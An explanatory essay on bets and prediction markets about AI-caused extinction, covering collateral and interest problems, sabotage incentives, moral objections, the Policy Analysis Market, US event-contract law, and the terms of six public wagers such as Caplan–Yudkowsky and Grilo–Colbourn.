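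Collateral removes much of this risk, but it creates a problem that Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen have both raised. Suppose a pessimist has $200 in savings. She takes $100 from an optimist, promises him $200 in thirteen years, and locks up $200 as security. She now has only $100 to spend before the end of the world, rather than $200, so the bet leaves her worse off even if she is right about extinction. If humanity survives, she loses $100.

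Interest on the locked money makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it. At 2% a year she needs to set aside only $155 now to have $200 in thirteen years, but that is still more than the $100 she receives. In general she has to lock up *k*/(1 + *r*)^*T* for each dollar she receives, which is more than a dollar whenever the bet pays the optimist better than ordinary lending. If both sides earn the same return on their savings, a fully secured bet that attracts the optimist always leaves the pessimist with less to spend today.

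She could instead spend everything and give no security. A commenter in *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's scheme, argued that a sceptic wouldn't lend to a believer on these terms, because he knows she will have spent all her money by the date she expects the world to end and won't be able to repay him.

Others in the discussion pointed out that Alice could offer her house as security and keep living in it. This is an exception to the dilemma, because she can borrow against the house but can't spend it while she lives there. A bank might also lend against it, though, so she has to compare the bet with a mortgage. The bet is most useful to an owner whom banks turn down, for example because her income is irregular, provided that she and the optimist can write an enforceable contract.

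Yudkowsky had once proposed an apocalypse market of his own, in which people who expected the world to end later would pay gold each year to people who expected it to end sooner, and get back twice as much if the earlier date passed. Hanson replied that such trades would only recover ordinary interest rates, which already mix people's preference for having money early with their beliefs about whether anyone will have to repay. In the discussion of Jones's scheme, Yudkowsky called this objection "a bit knockdown" and said he should have conceded at the time, though he still took Caplan's $100 some years later.

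### Who learns from losing

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that people who greatly overestimate the risk of an existential catastrophe and bet on it will gradually lose all their money, while people who underestimate the risk will lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, and in most cases nothing then either. He considers this asymmetry a bigger problem than the difficulty of collecting bets from people who have died, since some catastrophes would be slow or leave survivors.

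To see how this affects a price, suppose two equally rich groups of traders bet on extinction every year and winners can always collect. The pessimists think the risk is 10% a year, and the optimists think it is zero. Each group divides its money between the two outcomes according to its beliefs, so the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, and starts at 5%. Each year that humanity survives, some money passes from the pessimists to the optimists. After twenty years, the pessimists hold about 11% of the money, and the price is about 1%.

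Suppose the pessimists were right that the risk was 10% a year. Humanity would have had about a 12% chance of surviving the twenty years, and any survivors would find that the pessimists had lost every bet. This would happen even if no trader lied or tried to manipulate the price. If the groups had been betting on floods in a distant town, the group that ruled floods out would have lost all its money at the first flood, and the price would have risen to 10%. The price in an extinction market can fall as people survive, but it can never make the upward jump that would correct it.

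Some of the fall is reasonable. Twenty quiet years are more likely if the optimists are right, and an observer who began undecided between the two groups should have changed her mind by just as much. But the example assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most people who fear AI think the danger depends on how capable the systems are, so surviving the years of weak systems is poor evidence about the first year of very strong ones. A trader who started betting on extinction ten years too early would have little money left when her warning was most useful. As a remedy, Armstrong suggests betting on near misses, which happen more than once and leave people alive to learn from them.

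### Attempts to repair the bet

One proposal partly solves the collateral dilemma by setting the payment date later than the date that decides the bet. If the pessimist loses in January 2040 but has until January 2041 to pay, she can spend everything she has before the bet is decided and then earn the money back. Her collateral is her ability to work, which she can't spend in advance and doesn't have to lock up.

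This works well for $200, which many people could earn in a few days, but badly for $200,000, which most people couldn't save in a year. A loser who owed that much might prefer bankruptcy. The delay also assumes that people can still earn money in 2041, which is doubtful if AI is doing most of the work by then. So the dilemma is easiest to avoid when the stake is too small to show much about what somebody believes.

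Offering the same person several multiples would narrow the bound. Suppose a woman whose real interest rate is 2% agrees to repay triple after thirteen years but refuses to repay five times as much. The break-even probabilities for these offers are 57% and 74%, so her estimate should lie between them. If her rate is really 5%, the range becomes 37% to 62%. Either range would show that she takes the risk very seriously, which is much more than a single bet at double would show.

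To do better, the observer needs a separate measure of the bettor's interest rate. The study of Camping's followers used the Adventists' rate, which is reasonable over four weeks but much riskier over thirteen years. Offering loans with different due dates might help, since someone who thinks the danger lies between 2030 and 2035 should pay far more for a loan due in 2036 than for one due in 2029. But the chance of an ordinary default and her uncertainty about her future wealth also grow with time.

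The remaining reply is that a pessimist can gain from a prepaid bet even if she thinks extinction is almost certain, because the money is useful before then, particularly if she gives it to people trying to prevent extinction.

This shows that taking the pessimist's side can be rational, but it makes the odds harder to read as a probability. Suppose a campaigner with a rate of 2% thinks that a dollar does one and a half times as much good now as it would if she just had it to spend. Her break-even probability on the thirteen-year bet falls from 35% to 3%. She could sign the same contract as somebody who expects to be dead by 2040, while believing that humanity will very probably survive. The more good she thinks the money can do now, the less an observer can infer from her bet about how likely she thinks extinction is.

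## The view that such bets are dangerous or wrong

A bet on a disaster could be informative and still do harm. If a market pays people when many others die, someone might cause the deaths to collect. Some critics also think it is wrong to profit from mass death, or to make a game of it, even if the bets put nobody in danger. These objections have stopped one government project and shaped American law on prediction markets. But the critics mostly had terrorism and war in mind, where bettors can survive to collect their winnings, as nobody could after human extinction.

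### How a bet can reward harm

Anyone who bets on an event gains a reason to bring it about. A boxer who bets against himself can lose on purpose. The temptation is greatest when the event seems unlikely, because bets on unlikely events pay more. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a dam fails this year trades at 2 cents. A worker at the dam who spent $10,000 on these contracts would receive $500,000 if it failed, provided enough people were willing to sell to him.

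The same worker might know more than anyone else about the condition of the dam, so his trades would make the market more accurate if he traded honestly. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) makes the more general point that a trader sometimes has better information because he can influence the outcome. The paper models a market in which two players trade one after the other and then take actions that help determine the outcome. Employees of AI companies would often be in this position, since they know the most about dangerous models and have the most control over them. A market could ban them from trading, but it would then lose much of the information it was set up to collect.

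A market can also work as a bounty. Someone who wants a politician dead could bet a large sum that he will survive the year. Whoever takes the other side would gain from killing him, and the two bettors would never have to meet or agree on anything.

Some real trades have looked suspicious. In January 2026, someone bet about $32,000 that the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro would lose power, shortly before American forces captured him in a secret operation. The trader won more than $400,000. The timing suggests that the trader knew about the plan, but not that they caused it. Still, an official who could secretly place such a bet would have a personal reason to argue for the operation.

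Hanson reviewed the evidence on sabotage in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). He knew of nobody who had used financial markets to profit from sabotage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators looked for people who had bet on airline shares falling, and found nothing suspicious. When someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, the maker's share price fell, but nobody linked any trades to the poisonings.

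The closest case Hanson found was Roger Duronio, a well-paid employee of the financial firm PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio invested $20,000 in options that would pay off if the firm's share price fell, and then set off malicious code on 1,000 of its computers. He did $3 million of damage, but the share price didn't fall, and the authorities soon caught him.

Hanson thinks such schemes are rare because the people who could carry out an attack and those who could finance it both need secrecy, which makes it hard for them to find each other. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so an investor would need several attacks to be fairly confident of a profit, and each new saboteur he approached might turn him in. Someone who can do serious damage could also turn to extortion, which Hanson says needs less capital, although it carries a greater risk of getting caught.

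This evidence is less reassuring about a contract that pays on the disaster itself. Duronio's attack worked, but his bet failed because it depended on how investors would react. He would have won a bet that someone would disable 1,000 of the firm's computers. Life insurance is closer to that kind of bet because it pays on the death itself, and Hanson acknowledges that people have taken out life insurance planning to commit murder to collect it.

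### Who gains from which disaster

A prepaid bet on extinction largely removes the incentive to cause harm. The optimist pays up front and gets his money back only if people are still alive, which gives him another reason to want humanity to survive. The pessimist would escape her debt if everyone died, but she would die too, and hastening extinction would not get her any more money. Like a bank loan, the bet could in principle help finance someone who already wanted to kill everyone.

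An extinction contract that people can resell is a little more dangerous, because a holder can profit from a scare. Suppose a trader buys contracts at 2 cents and then arranges a frightening incident, such as an AI system breaking into a power company's computers. If the price rises to 6 cents, she can sell and triple her money without extinction occurring. Holders of the put options that Cowen recommends to AI pessimists can also profit from a scare.

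The danger is greatest with a disaster that most people would survive. A contract might pay if AI kills a million people in a single year. That is about one person in 8,000, so if the victims were spread across the world, someone who caused the disaster might face a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying in it. American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million or a little more when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At $10 million, that risk is equivalent to a loss of $1,250. A trader who cared only about herself would accept it for a profit of $50,000 if she thought she could avoid prison. Most people would be horrified by the idea, but in a market open to millions of strangers, some might not be.

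Bets on safety laws, which some pessimists prefer to bets on extinction, create a milder version of the problem. Suppose a pessimist bets $100 at even odds that Congress will pause the construction of large data centres. She already wanted the pause and gains another reason to campaign for it, but whoever accepts the bet has $100 to gain from blocking it. If she has to hand over her stake in advance, she also can't give that money to the campaign.

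All these sums are small compared with the money people already hope to make from AI. The two sides of the 2026 wager on AI-driven growth staked $300,000 between them, while technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. An employee with $5 million of shares in an AI company would gain $50,000 if an early release raised the share price by 1%. If money tempts anyone to take risks with a dangerous model, it is much more likely to be the money from shares like hers than from a $100 bet.

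But her shares give her a reason to want a model that customers will pay for, and a catastrophe would probably ruin the company. Someone who holds a disaster contract makes money from the catastrophe, so a much smaller sum could be dangerous if it reached a person able and willing to cause one.

### Paying for forecasts without paying for harm

Computer scientists have studied whether a sponsor can reward good forecasts without rewarding sabotage. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a payment scheme that does this "principal-aligned". The principal is the sponsor, and an undesirable action is one that leaves the sponsor worse off.

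A common way of paying forecasters illustrates the problem. Suppose a company asks an engineer for *q*, the probability of an accident this year, and pays her as follows:

- if there is an accident, $100 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- if there is no accident, $100 × (1 − *q*²)

This formula is a proper scoring rule, which means she can expect to earn the most by reporting what she believes. If she honestly says 90%, she gets $99 after an accident and $19 otherwise, so she then stands to gain $80 from an accident.

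The company can solve this by promising her a further $100 if there is no accident, whatever she forecasts. The bonus doesn't change which forecast is best for her, because it is the same for all of them. But if she forecasts 90%, she now receives $119 without an accident and $99 with one. Even if she forecasts 100%, she gets $100 either way, so she has no reason to cause the accident.

Shi and colleagues worked out which proper scoring rules are principal-aligned and found that these rules become expensive when many people take part. In the worst case, with *n* forecasters, the principal must pay roughly *n* times as much as under a scheme that ignores the risk of forecasters doing harm. Loosely, this is because every forecaster who might do harm needs her own bonus. If 1,000 people each need $100, the sponsor owes them $100,000 in a year when nothing goes wrong. A sponsor can cap the cost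 of an ordinary subsidised market however many people trade, because each trader earns money only by improving on the forecast before hers.

Hanson suggests a cheaper method that relies on what people already stand to lose. In his example, an employee would gain $200 in professional reputation if his project finished on time. Even with a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, he would be $100 better off if it finished on time. The company can let him buy that contract if it thinks a $100 gain is enough to keep him from sabotaging the project.

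By this reasoning, a sponsor needn't pay traders a bonus for not causing extinction, since extinction would kill them too. For a disaster that kills a million people, a trader's own risk of death offsets only about $1,250 in winnings on the figures above. The sponsor would have to keep each person's possible winnings below that, or rely on conscience and fear of prison to deter anyone who could win more. A determined saboteur could also get around the limit by opening several accounts.

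Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's collection includes other remedies, such as letting investigators see who made suspicious trades or limiting bets to large totals that no individual can influence. Limiting bets to totals works well for something like national unemployment, but it would be less reliable for AI, because many pessimists think that one company, or even a small team, could cause a global disaster.

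The possibility of sabotage also makes a price harder to interpret. If a contract on an AI disaster trades at 3 cents, traders might think the disaster is 3% likely without any interference. Or they might think it is 2% likely without interference and add 1% for the chance that someone causes it to win the bet, a risk that the market itself would have created.

Someone might also trade to mislead others. An AI company could sell disaster contracts at a loss to push the price down and make its products look safe. Hanson argues that such attempts usually fail, and can even make prices more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit from the manipulator. This is a good argument about disasters that leave survivors. But nobody could collect on underpriced extinction contracts, so the company could hold their price down for years and keep the buyers' money.

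### Profiting from death

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to some bets on death even when they endanger nobody. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) he discusses death pools, in which players pay a small fee and list celebrities they expect to die within the year. The player with the most correct guesses wins the money. Few players would think of killing anyone, but Sandel worries that the game leads them to treat the deaths of strangers as entertainment and gives them a reason to be pleased when someone on their list dies.

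Sandel also discusses viaticals, an investment that spread during the AIDS epidemic. An investor bought a dying patient's life insurance policy, paid the remaining premiums, and collected when the patient died. The patient got money while he could still use it, perhaps for medical care. But the investor earned more the sooner the patient died, and investors lost money when new drugs began to keep AIDS patients alive in the 1990s.

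Like a viatical, a prepaid extinction bet gives money now to someone who expects to die too soon to use it later. But a viatical investor gains from an early death, whereas Caplan wins his bet with Yudkowsky only if humanity survives, so he has no financial reason to welcome anyone's death.

The pessimist is harder to judge, because she has taken money on the belief that everyone may die. But she hopes to lose the bet, just as a homeowner who buys fire insurance hopes to lose his, and nobody thinks he is wrong to bet on his own house burning down. If the pessimist is right, she will also be among the victims, whereas players in a death pool bet on other people's deaths.

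Sandel's concern about attitudes could still apply to the audience. If people follow an extinction bet as a contest between two well-known people, they may start to treat the deaths of eight billion people as a detail of the contest. Caplan's joke about the Last Days may also not be funny to people who expect AI to kill their children.

The moral objection is much stronger against someone who buys a contract that pays out if an AI disaster kills a million other people than against a homeowner who buys fire insurance. She might sincerely hope not to collect, but his insurance only replaces what he lost in a fire, while she may have lost nothing and would then profit from other people's deaths.

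### The comparison with life insurance

Defenders of these markets often point out that people once condemned life insurance in similar terms. Most European countries banned it until the nineteenth century, and critics said nobody should put a price on a human life. England allowed it, and by the eighteenth century English gamblers were taking out policies on strangers, including public figures who had fallen ill. Parliament responded with the Life Assurance Act of 1774, which required the buyer to have an insurable interest in the person's life, which in practice means the buyer must stand to lose something if the person dies.

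The history gives some defenders less support than they want, because life insurance became respectable in a form that excluded bets on strangers. A contract on a million distant deaths looks more like the bets that Parliament banned. Hanson himself compares limits on who may trade in a market with the insurable-interest rule. A bet on extinction fits that rule better, because everyone has an interest in humanity's survival.

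The economist Alvin Roth, in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), observes that many people once thought it wrong to charge interest on loans, which is now routine, while societies that once accepted slavery came to abhor it. So the fact that many people find extinction bets distasteful doesn't settle whether the bets are wrong. But Roth also thinks economists should take such feelings seriously, because they can prevent a market from existing. He notes that people often accept something until money changes hands. For example, many approve of donating kidneys but object to selling them. Similarly, someone willing to answer a survey about extinction might take offence at an invitation to bet on it.

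### Whether saving lives would justify the distaste

A market that saved lives might be worth having even if it disgusted people. Sandel accepts that this could justify a market for bets on terrorism, but he thinks people should still find it repugnant.

Suppose a contract pays out if an AI disaster kills a million people, and a government that sees its price rising acts on a warning it would otherwise have missed. If this lowers the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.9%, it saves 1,000 lives a year on average. If the reward for sabotage raises the chance by 0.01 percentage points, it causes 100 deaths a year on average. The market would save lives overall on these figures, but nobody knows the real ones. The benefit also depends on officials acting on the price, whereas a saboteur only needs to know that the contract exists.

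Traders who expect to be paid if a disaster happens have a reason to reveal what they know about it, but also a reason to cause it, so it is hard to get the benefit without the danger. An extinction contract gives them little reason to do either, because they would not expect to collect. It is therefore among the safest disaster contracts to trade but also among the least informative.

Moral objections can also distort a price by keeping people out of the market. Suppose 100 people with equal amounts of money might trade on whether an AI disaster will happen. Half think it is 20% likely and half think it is 2% likely, so the price would be about 11% if it reflected their average belief. If 30 of the more worried people refuse to trade because they think it is wrong to profit from deaths, the price would fall to about 7%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

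Moral objections to such bets weaken the argument that refusing to bet shows a lack of belief. A mother whose child is seriously ill would probably refuse to bet on the child's death at any odds, and nobody would conclude that she was sure of a recovery. Some people who fear AI may feel the same way about betting on the deaths of everyone they know. But the objection is easy to claim, and it is less convincing from someone who bets on wars and epidemics.

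### The Policy Analysis Market

The most famous dispute about betting on violence concerned the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research funding agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Hanson's university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, describes him as one of the market's principal architects from 2001 to 2003. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in eight countries in and around the Middle East, including Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

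According to Hanson, the market would have focused on broad trends. Traders might have bet, for example, on how much the chance of unrest in Saudi Arabia depended on whether American troops left. An official deciding whether to withdraw the troops could have compared the price of a bet on unrest if they stayed with the price if they left.

The project became public in a very different form in July 2003, when the *New York Post* reported that DARPA was planning a market in which people could bet on where and when terrorists would strike. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan warned that terrorists could drive up the price of an attack they were planning and profit from it, or place false bets to mislead the intelligence agencies. The examples on the project's website made it easier to criticize, because they included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean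 missile attack. Senator Barbara Boxer said there was "something very sick about it" and wanted to end the careers of the people responsible. The Pentagon cancelled the market within days of the first reports, before trading had begun.

The senators described two real dangers, but a terrorist would have had trouble exploiting both with the same bet. If he bought contracts on his own attack, he would have pushed up the price and warned the authorities. To mislead them, he would have had to bet against the attack and lose that money when it happened. A rich organisation might have accepted the loss. Hanson considers the possibility that terrorists would save this deception for their largest attacks, so that the market would predict most attacks better but miss the worst ones more often. As a partial remedy, he suggests contracts on how much harm attacks cause rather than on whether they happen.

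Hahn and Tetlock strongly disagreed with Boxer about ending careers, but they conceded that a market in terrorism might have been unworkable. Terrorists could have studied the same prices as the government and learned something about its security plans. The public would also have been outraged if a terrorist had profited from inside information.

Hanson (2007) called the project "a thwarted experiment" in the subtitle of *The Policy Analysis Market*. The episode is good evidence of what American politicians would tolerate in 2003, but because nobody ever traded, it provides no evidence about whether such a market would encourage violence or help prevent it.

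### American law on contracts about war and death

In 2010 Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, the power to block some contracts on events under a provision lawyers call the Special Rule, 7 U.S.C. 7a-2(c)(5)(C). The Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026) explains that the contract must involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity, and the CFTC must also decide that it is against the public interest. The CFTC's own regulation, 17 CFR 40.11, was stricter when the agency adopted it in 2011. It barred exchanges from listing contracts on any of the five named activities.

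The agency returned to the subject in 2026, after prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket had become large businesses. In June, PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026) reported that the CFTC had proposed new restrictions on contracts about war and terrorism. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the agency approved the final rule on 4 December and that it takes effect 60 days later. The rule sets out how the CFTC will decide whether a contract is against the public interest. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), a review will take 90 days, and the CFTC can add similar activities to the list through further regulations.

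Courts still disagree about how much authority the CFTC has over event contracts, particularly those on sports. In October 2026 the agency proposed to strengthen its claim by adding event contracts to its definition of a swap, a type of financial contract it regulates.

The statute's list clearly covers a contract on whether two countries will go to war. It would usually cover a contract on a nuclear strike too, since the strike would be an act of war or terrorism, although an accidental explosion might be neither. The list includes assassination but not death from natural causes, so a contract on whether an elderly leader will die this year seems to fall outside it, unless the CFTC adds such contracts as a similar activity.

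The list doesn't mention AI or extinction either. If terrorists used AI to kill a million people, a contract on the disaster would involve terrorism. If an AI system did it without anyone's instructions, it is less clear whether the list would cover the contract, because criminal law applies to people and companies. An extinction contract that covered every cause would include nuclear war, so the CFTC could argue for reviewing it. To block the contract, the agency would still have to find that it was against the public interest. An exchange might not think the review worth the trouble, because no buyer could ever collect on the contract.

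The statute classifies contracts by the type of event, but the danger of sabotage depends mainly on whether the winners would survive to collect. The CFTC could therefore have clearer grounds to block an extinction contract that covers nuclear war than a contract on an AI accident that kills a million people, even though the accident contract gives traders a much stronger reason to cause harm. The Special Rule also applies only to contracts listed on exchanges, so it doesn't cover a private bet like the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky.

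## The wagers on AI extinction made so far

Only six bets on whether AI will kill everyone seem to be on public record. The optimists in all six have paid a total of about $16,000. Yudkowsky was the pessimist in two of the bets, and Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, was the pessimist in the other four.

Colbourn's largest bet is with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had given mostly to AI safety before he came to prefer animal welfare. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) announced that he had sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and that Colbourn would owe €20,000 if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The next year a forum user, bruce (2025), reported in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom* that they had given $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for two later payments from Colbourn,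 and called the agreement a conditional gift. Caplan (2026) announced in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April that he had paid $250 to Colbourn, whose name he spelled "Greg Colburn".

| Optimist | Pessimist | Date | Optimist pays first | Pessimist repays if people survive | Repayment due | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | Yudkowsky | 2008 | $10 | $1,000, but only if superintelligent AI arrives | No deadline | Depends on the date |
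| Caplan | Yudkowsky | January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| A user of X | Colbourn | 2023 or 2024 | About $30 | About $60 | Five years later | 15% |
| Grilo | Colbourn | Mid-2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce | Colbourn | March 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan | Colbourn | April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 21% |

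The last column shows the optimist's return if humanity survives and the pessimist pays. The returns are after inflation because the repayments rise with consumer prices, except perhaps in the small bet made on X, whose full terms aren't public.

bruce wrote that the implied odds were less favourable than in Grilo's bet. That is true of the multiple, since bruce gets back only one and a half times the gift while Grilo doubles his money. But part of bruce's money was due back after only sixteen months, so the two earn about the same per year.

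A seventh bet is sometimes listed with these. The *bets registry* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, records that a user called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2012 in return for $200 in 2112, adjusted for inflation, if disease, old age, work and natural birth all still exist. Yudkowsky could win without anybody dying, because a cure for ageing would be enough. If MixedNuts wins, the return is only 0.7% a year after inflation. Few lenders offer such a low rate, so Yudkowsky had good reason to accept the bet whatever he expected of the next century.

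### Which bets are still open

None of the six has reached its final date. The first repayment due under any of them was Colbourn's first instalment to bruce, $3,125 plus inflation, in July 2026. The payment was conditional on a world population above one billion, and the population was more than eight billion, so Colbourn owed the money. Neither he nor bruce seems to have said publicly whether Colbourn paid it. Their silence is weak evidence of a default, since people seldom announce paying a debt on time.

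If enough people are alive in January 2028, Colbourn will owe Grilo €20,000 and bruce $4,375, both adjusted for inflation. Both of Caplan's bets run until 1 January 2030. The bet from 2008 has no deadline, and LessWrong lists it under "Bets decided eventually".

There is still no public evidence about whether pessimists repay, so part of the 21% returns in the table may be compensation for the chance that Colbourn doesn't pay.

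### Ten dollars against a thousand

The 2008 bet began in the comments on Yudkowsky's blog post *disjunctions antipredictions etc*. A commenter called Unknown predicted that somebody would design a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term at the time for making an AI's goals safe for people, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything in that situation. If so, he would take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true.

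Unknown mailed Yudkowsky the $10, with a way to prove later who had sent it, and then asked whether it had arrived. Unknown didn't want Yudkowsky to claim in 20 or 30 years that he had never received the money.

Of these bets, this one comes closest to addressing how dangerous superintelligent AI would be once it existed, which is the question people most want answered. Yudkowsky owes nothing until the AI arrives, whereas in the later bets the pessimist loses if AI progress is merely slow. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if there is a 1% chance that he'll have to pay. Someone who was sure that such an AI would eventually be built should therefore accept these terms only if they thought humanity had a 1% chance or less of surviving it.

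Interest raises the break-even probability a little. If Yudkowsky expected to pay after 30 years and could earn 2% a year in the meantime, he would break even with a 1.8% chance of having to pay. The future value of money, which he asked about, matters much more. If a superintelligent AI made people so rich that $1,000 was worth only as much as $100 is today, he could have accepted with a 10% chance of having to pay. Few people would work this out carefully for $10, however.

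Still, the offer influenced Unknown, who admitted to having updated "a very small amount" towards Yudkowsky's position because it was surprising that he would bet at all. Advocates of betting hope for this effect, but it is hard to find another recorded example among the extinction bets.

Another commenter in the same thread promised to pay $1,000 if he was still alive and free several weeks after the release of an unfriendly superintelligence, out of gratitude for his good luck. Someone replied that the promise would produce information only if he sold it to the highest bidder. The reply was correct, because he asked for nothing in return and so could have made the promise however much or little he feared AI.

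### What Yudkowsky and Caplan said about their bet

Yudkowsky explained his bet with Caplan in the comments below Caplan's announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo in its Go match with the champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan had meanwhile won all of his bets again. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability" by betting that AI would destroy the world before 2030.

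The contract includes the joke too, requiring Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to use Caplan's talent to save it. One reader took this seriously enough to suggest that Yudkowsky saw the bet as cheap insurance, in case Caplan's record somehow influenced events. Another replied that Yudkowsky couldn't have thought this at all likely.

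Yudkowsky said he had no strong view about the odds, but he allowed that readers might infer something from the date. When he imagined what he could get out of Caplan's winning streak, survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. Readers can probably learn more about his expectations in 2017 from that remark than from the $100. A reader called Silas Barta mocked the idea that anyone could prove he was sincere about the most serious question of the day with a sum so small relative to his income.

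Caplan saw the bet as mainly a wager on interest rates, but that view doesn't give a number for the extinction risk either. He thought it "highly unlikely" that real rates would reach 5.5%, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. So he put the risk far below a chance he already considered small, which nobody could have worked out from the bet's terms.

Caplan called his 2026 bet with Colbourn a much better deal for himself because the wait was shorter. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster than most people expected, which made his defeat even more foreseeable.

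A pessimist in 2026 may well think the annual risk of extinction has gone up, but there are far fewer years left in which to be right. For a pessimist who can borrow at a real rate of 5%, the 2017 bet breaks even if the risk is about 0.5% a year, while the 2026 bet breaks even at about 13% a year. Someone whose estimate rose from 1% a year to 10% would therefore have been right to take the first bet and refuse the second, even though she had become more worried.

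### What Grilo and Colbourn said about theirs

Colbourn had told Grilo that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) was zero to five years away, and that the chance of doom if it arrived was about 90%. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. These are among the most extreme views on each side. The two men agreed on terms within a few weeks.

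Grilo explained that he keeps his savings in a fund of global shares, which returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet. Colbourn promised €20,000, so Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of it for the bet to match the fund, and he expected about 90%.

Grilo estimated that the chance of extinction before the deadline was less than one in two million, so practically all of the missing 10% must have been for the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay in full. But somebody who trusted Colbourn completely and thought extinction was 35% likely could have signed the same contract. Grilo's acceptance is therefore compatible with estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of about a million, and readers know his estimate only because he wrote it down.

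He made the bet to raise more money for animals. He calculated that it would lead to about $8,700 in extra donations, which he planned to give to The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for better treatment of farmed chickens. He also liked that his €10,000 went to an organisation and not to Colbourn personally. He wrote that this felt like making a large donation, which he was used to doing and could more easily justify to his family.

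In the discussion below the post, Colbourn said the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and elsewhere he gave a 50% chance that doom would mean he never had to repay. These figures don't necessarily conflict with his 90%, which applies only if AGI arrives. If he thought there was a 56% chance of AGI arriving early enough to cause extinction before the deadline, he would get about 50% for the period of the bet, and the 60% could cover a longer period. Grilo understood Colbourn's median date for extinction to be slightly after January 2028, which would make the chance of not having to repay a little under half.

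A 50% chance of extinction is enough to justify the bet for anyone willing to pay some interest. But Colbourn also gave three other reasons, each of which might have been enough on its own.

He expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived. He thought one success among ten start-up investments would be enough, or another large rise in cryptocurrencies. Somebody who expects such returns should borrow money and repay double whenever he can, even if he is certain that nobody will die. He also thought that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If he cared mostly about what the money could do for the campaign, that belief would also justify the bet at a very low risk of extinction. He said his major motivation was to signal his belief by staking money on it, and to press people who dismissed the danger to do the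 same.

His acceptance therefore doesn't establish a useful minimum for his probability. The evidence that he meant the 50% is his own statement, which there is no particular reason to doubt.

Grilo and bruce supplied about 98% of the money that optimists have paid in these bets, and both sent it directly to PauseAI organisations. Caplan's picture of a pessimist with extra money to spend before the world ends hardly applies to their bets, because Colbourn was borrowing to pay for a campaign.

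### Whether a loan would have been cheaper

In a comment on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet even if he was right about AI. Stein-Perlman thought the bet amounted to a four-year personal loan, which Colbourn could get elsewhere on much better terms. He could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about 15,000 in four years. He could also have given 10,000 of his own money, and if he couldn't afford to, Grilo should worry about whether he would be able to pay in 2028.

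Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him. He had substantial assets but no stable income, and lenders had already refused him a mortgage. He could get loans secured on cryptocurrency through Aave, an automated lending service, at about 10% interest. But the rate could change, and he thought it might go above 15% over five years. He would also risk losing the cryptocurrency he had pledged.

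By his own figures, the loan still looks cheaper than the bet. A debt of €10,000 would grow over the period of the bet to about €14,200 at 10% interest or about €16,700 at 15%, while he owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Extinction would cancel either debt. But Grilo asked for no security, which must have been worth something to a man who expected cryptocurrency prices to rise but knew they could crash.

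Someone in the discussion suggested another way to borrow. An investor with $20,000 in shares could sell them, put $10,000 into an investment with double exposure to the market, and spend the rest. His returns would be about the same as before, less the cost of the borrowing. Colbourn pointed out that a 50% fall in the market would wipe out the investment, and asked why everyone wasn't doing this if it was so easy.

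Grilo's answer was better than Colbourn's. He argued that if bank loans are cheaper than bets, a pessimist should take loans until the next one costs as much as a bet, and then do both. His advice makes sense for somebody who has reached the limit of his credit, as Colbourn more or less had.

Another commenter noted that Colbourn might rather pay Grilo than a bank, because the money would go to animal charities. Colbourn approved of Grilo's concern for animals but said he would have made the bet anyway.

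Publicity is probably the best explanation of why Colbourn accepted a deal so much more expensive than a personal loan. He regarded the difference in cost partly as the price of that publicity. One participant in the long forum discussion about the bet defended him by pointing out that a personal loan would not have prompted such a discussion.

### Whether bets made for publicity are bad evidence

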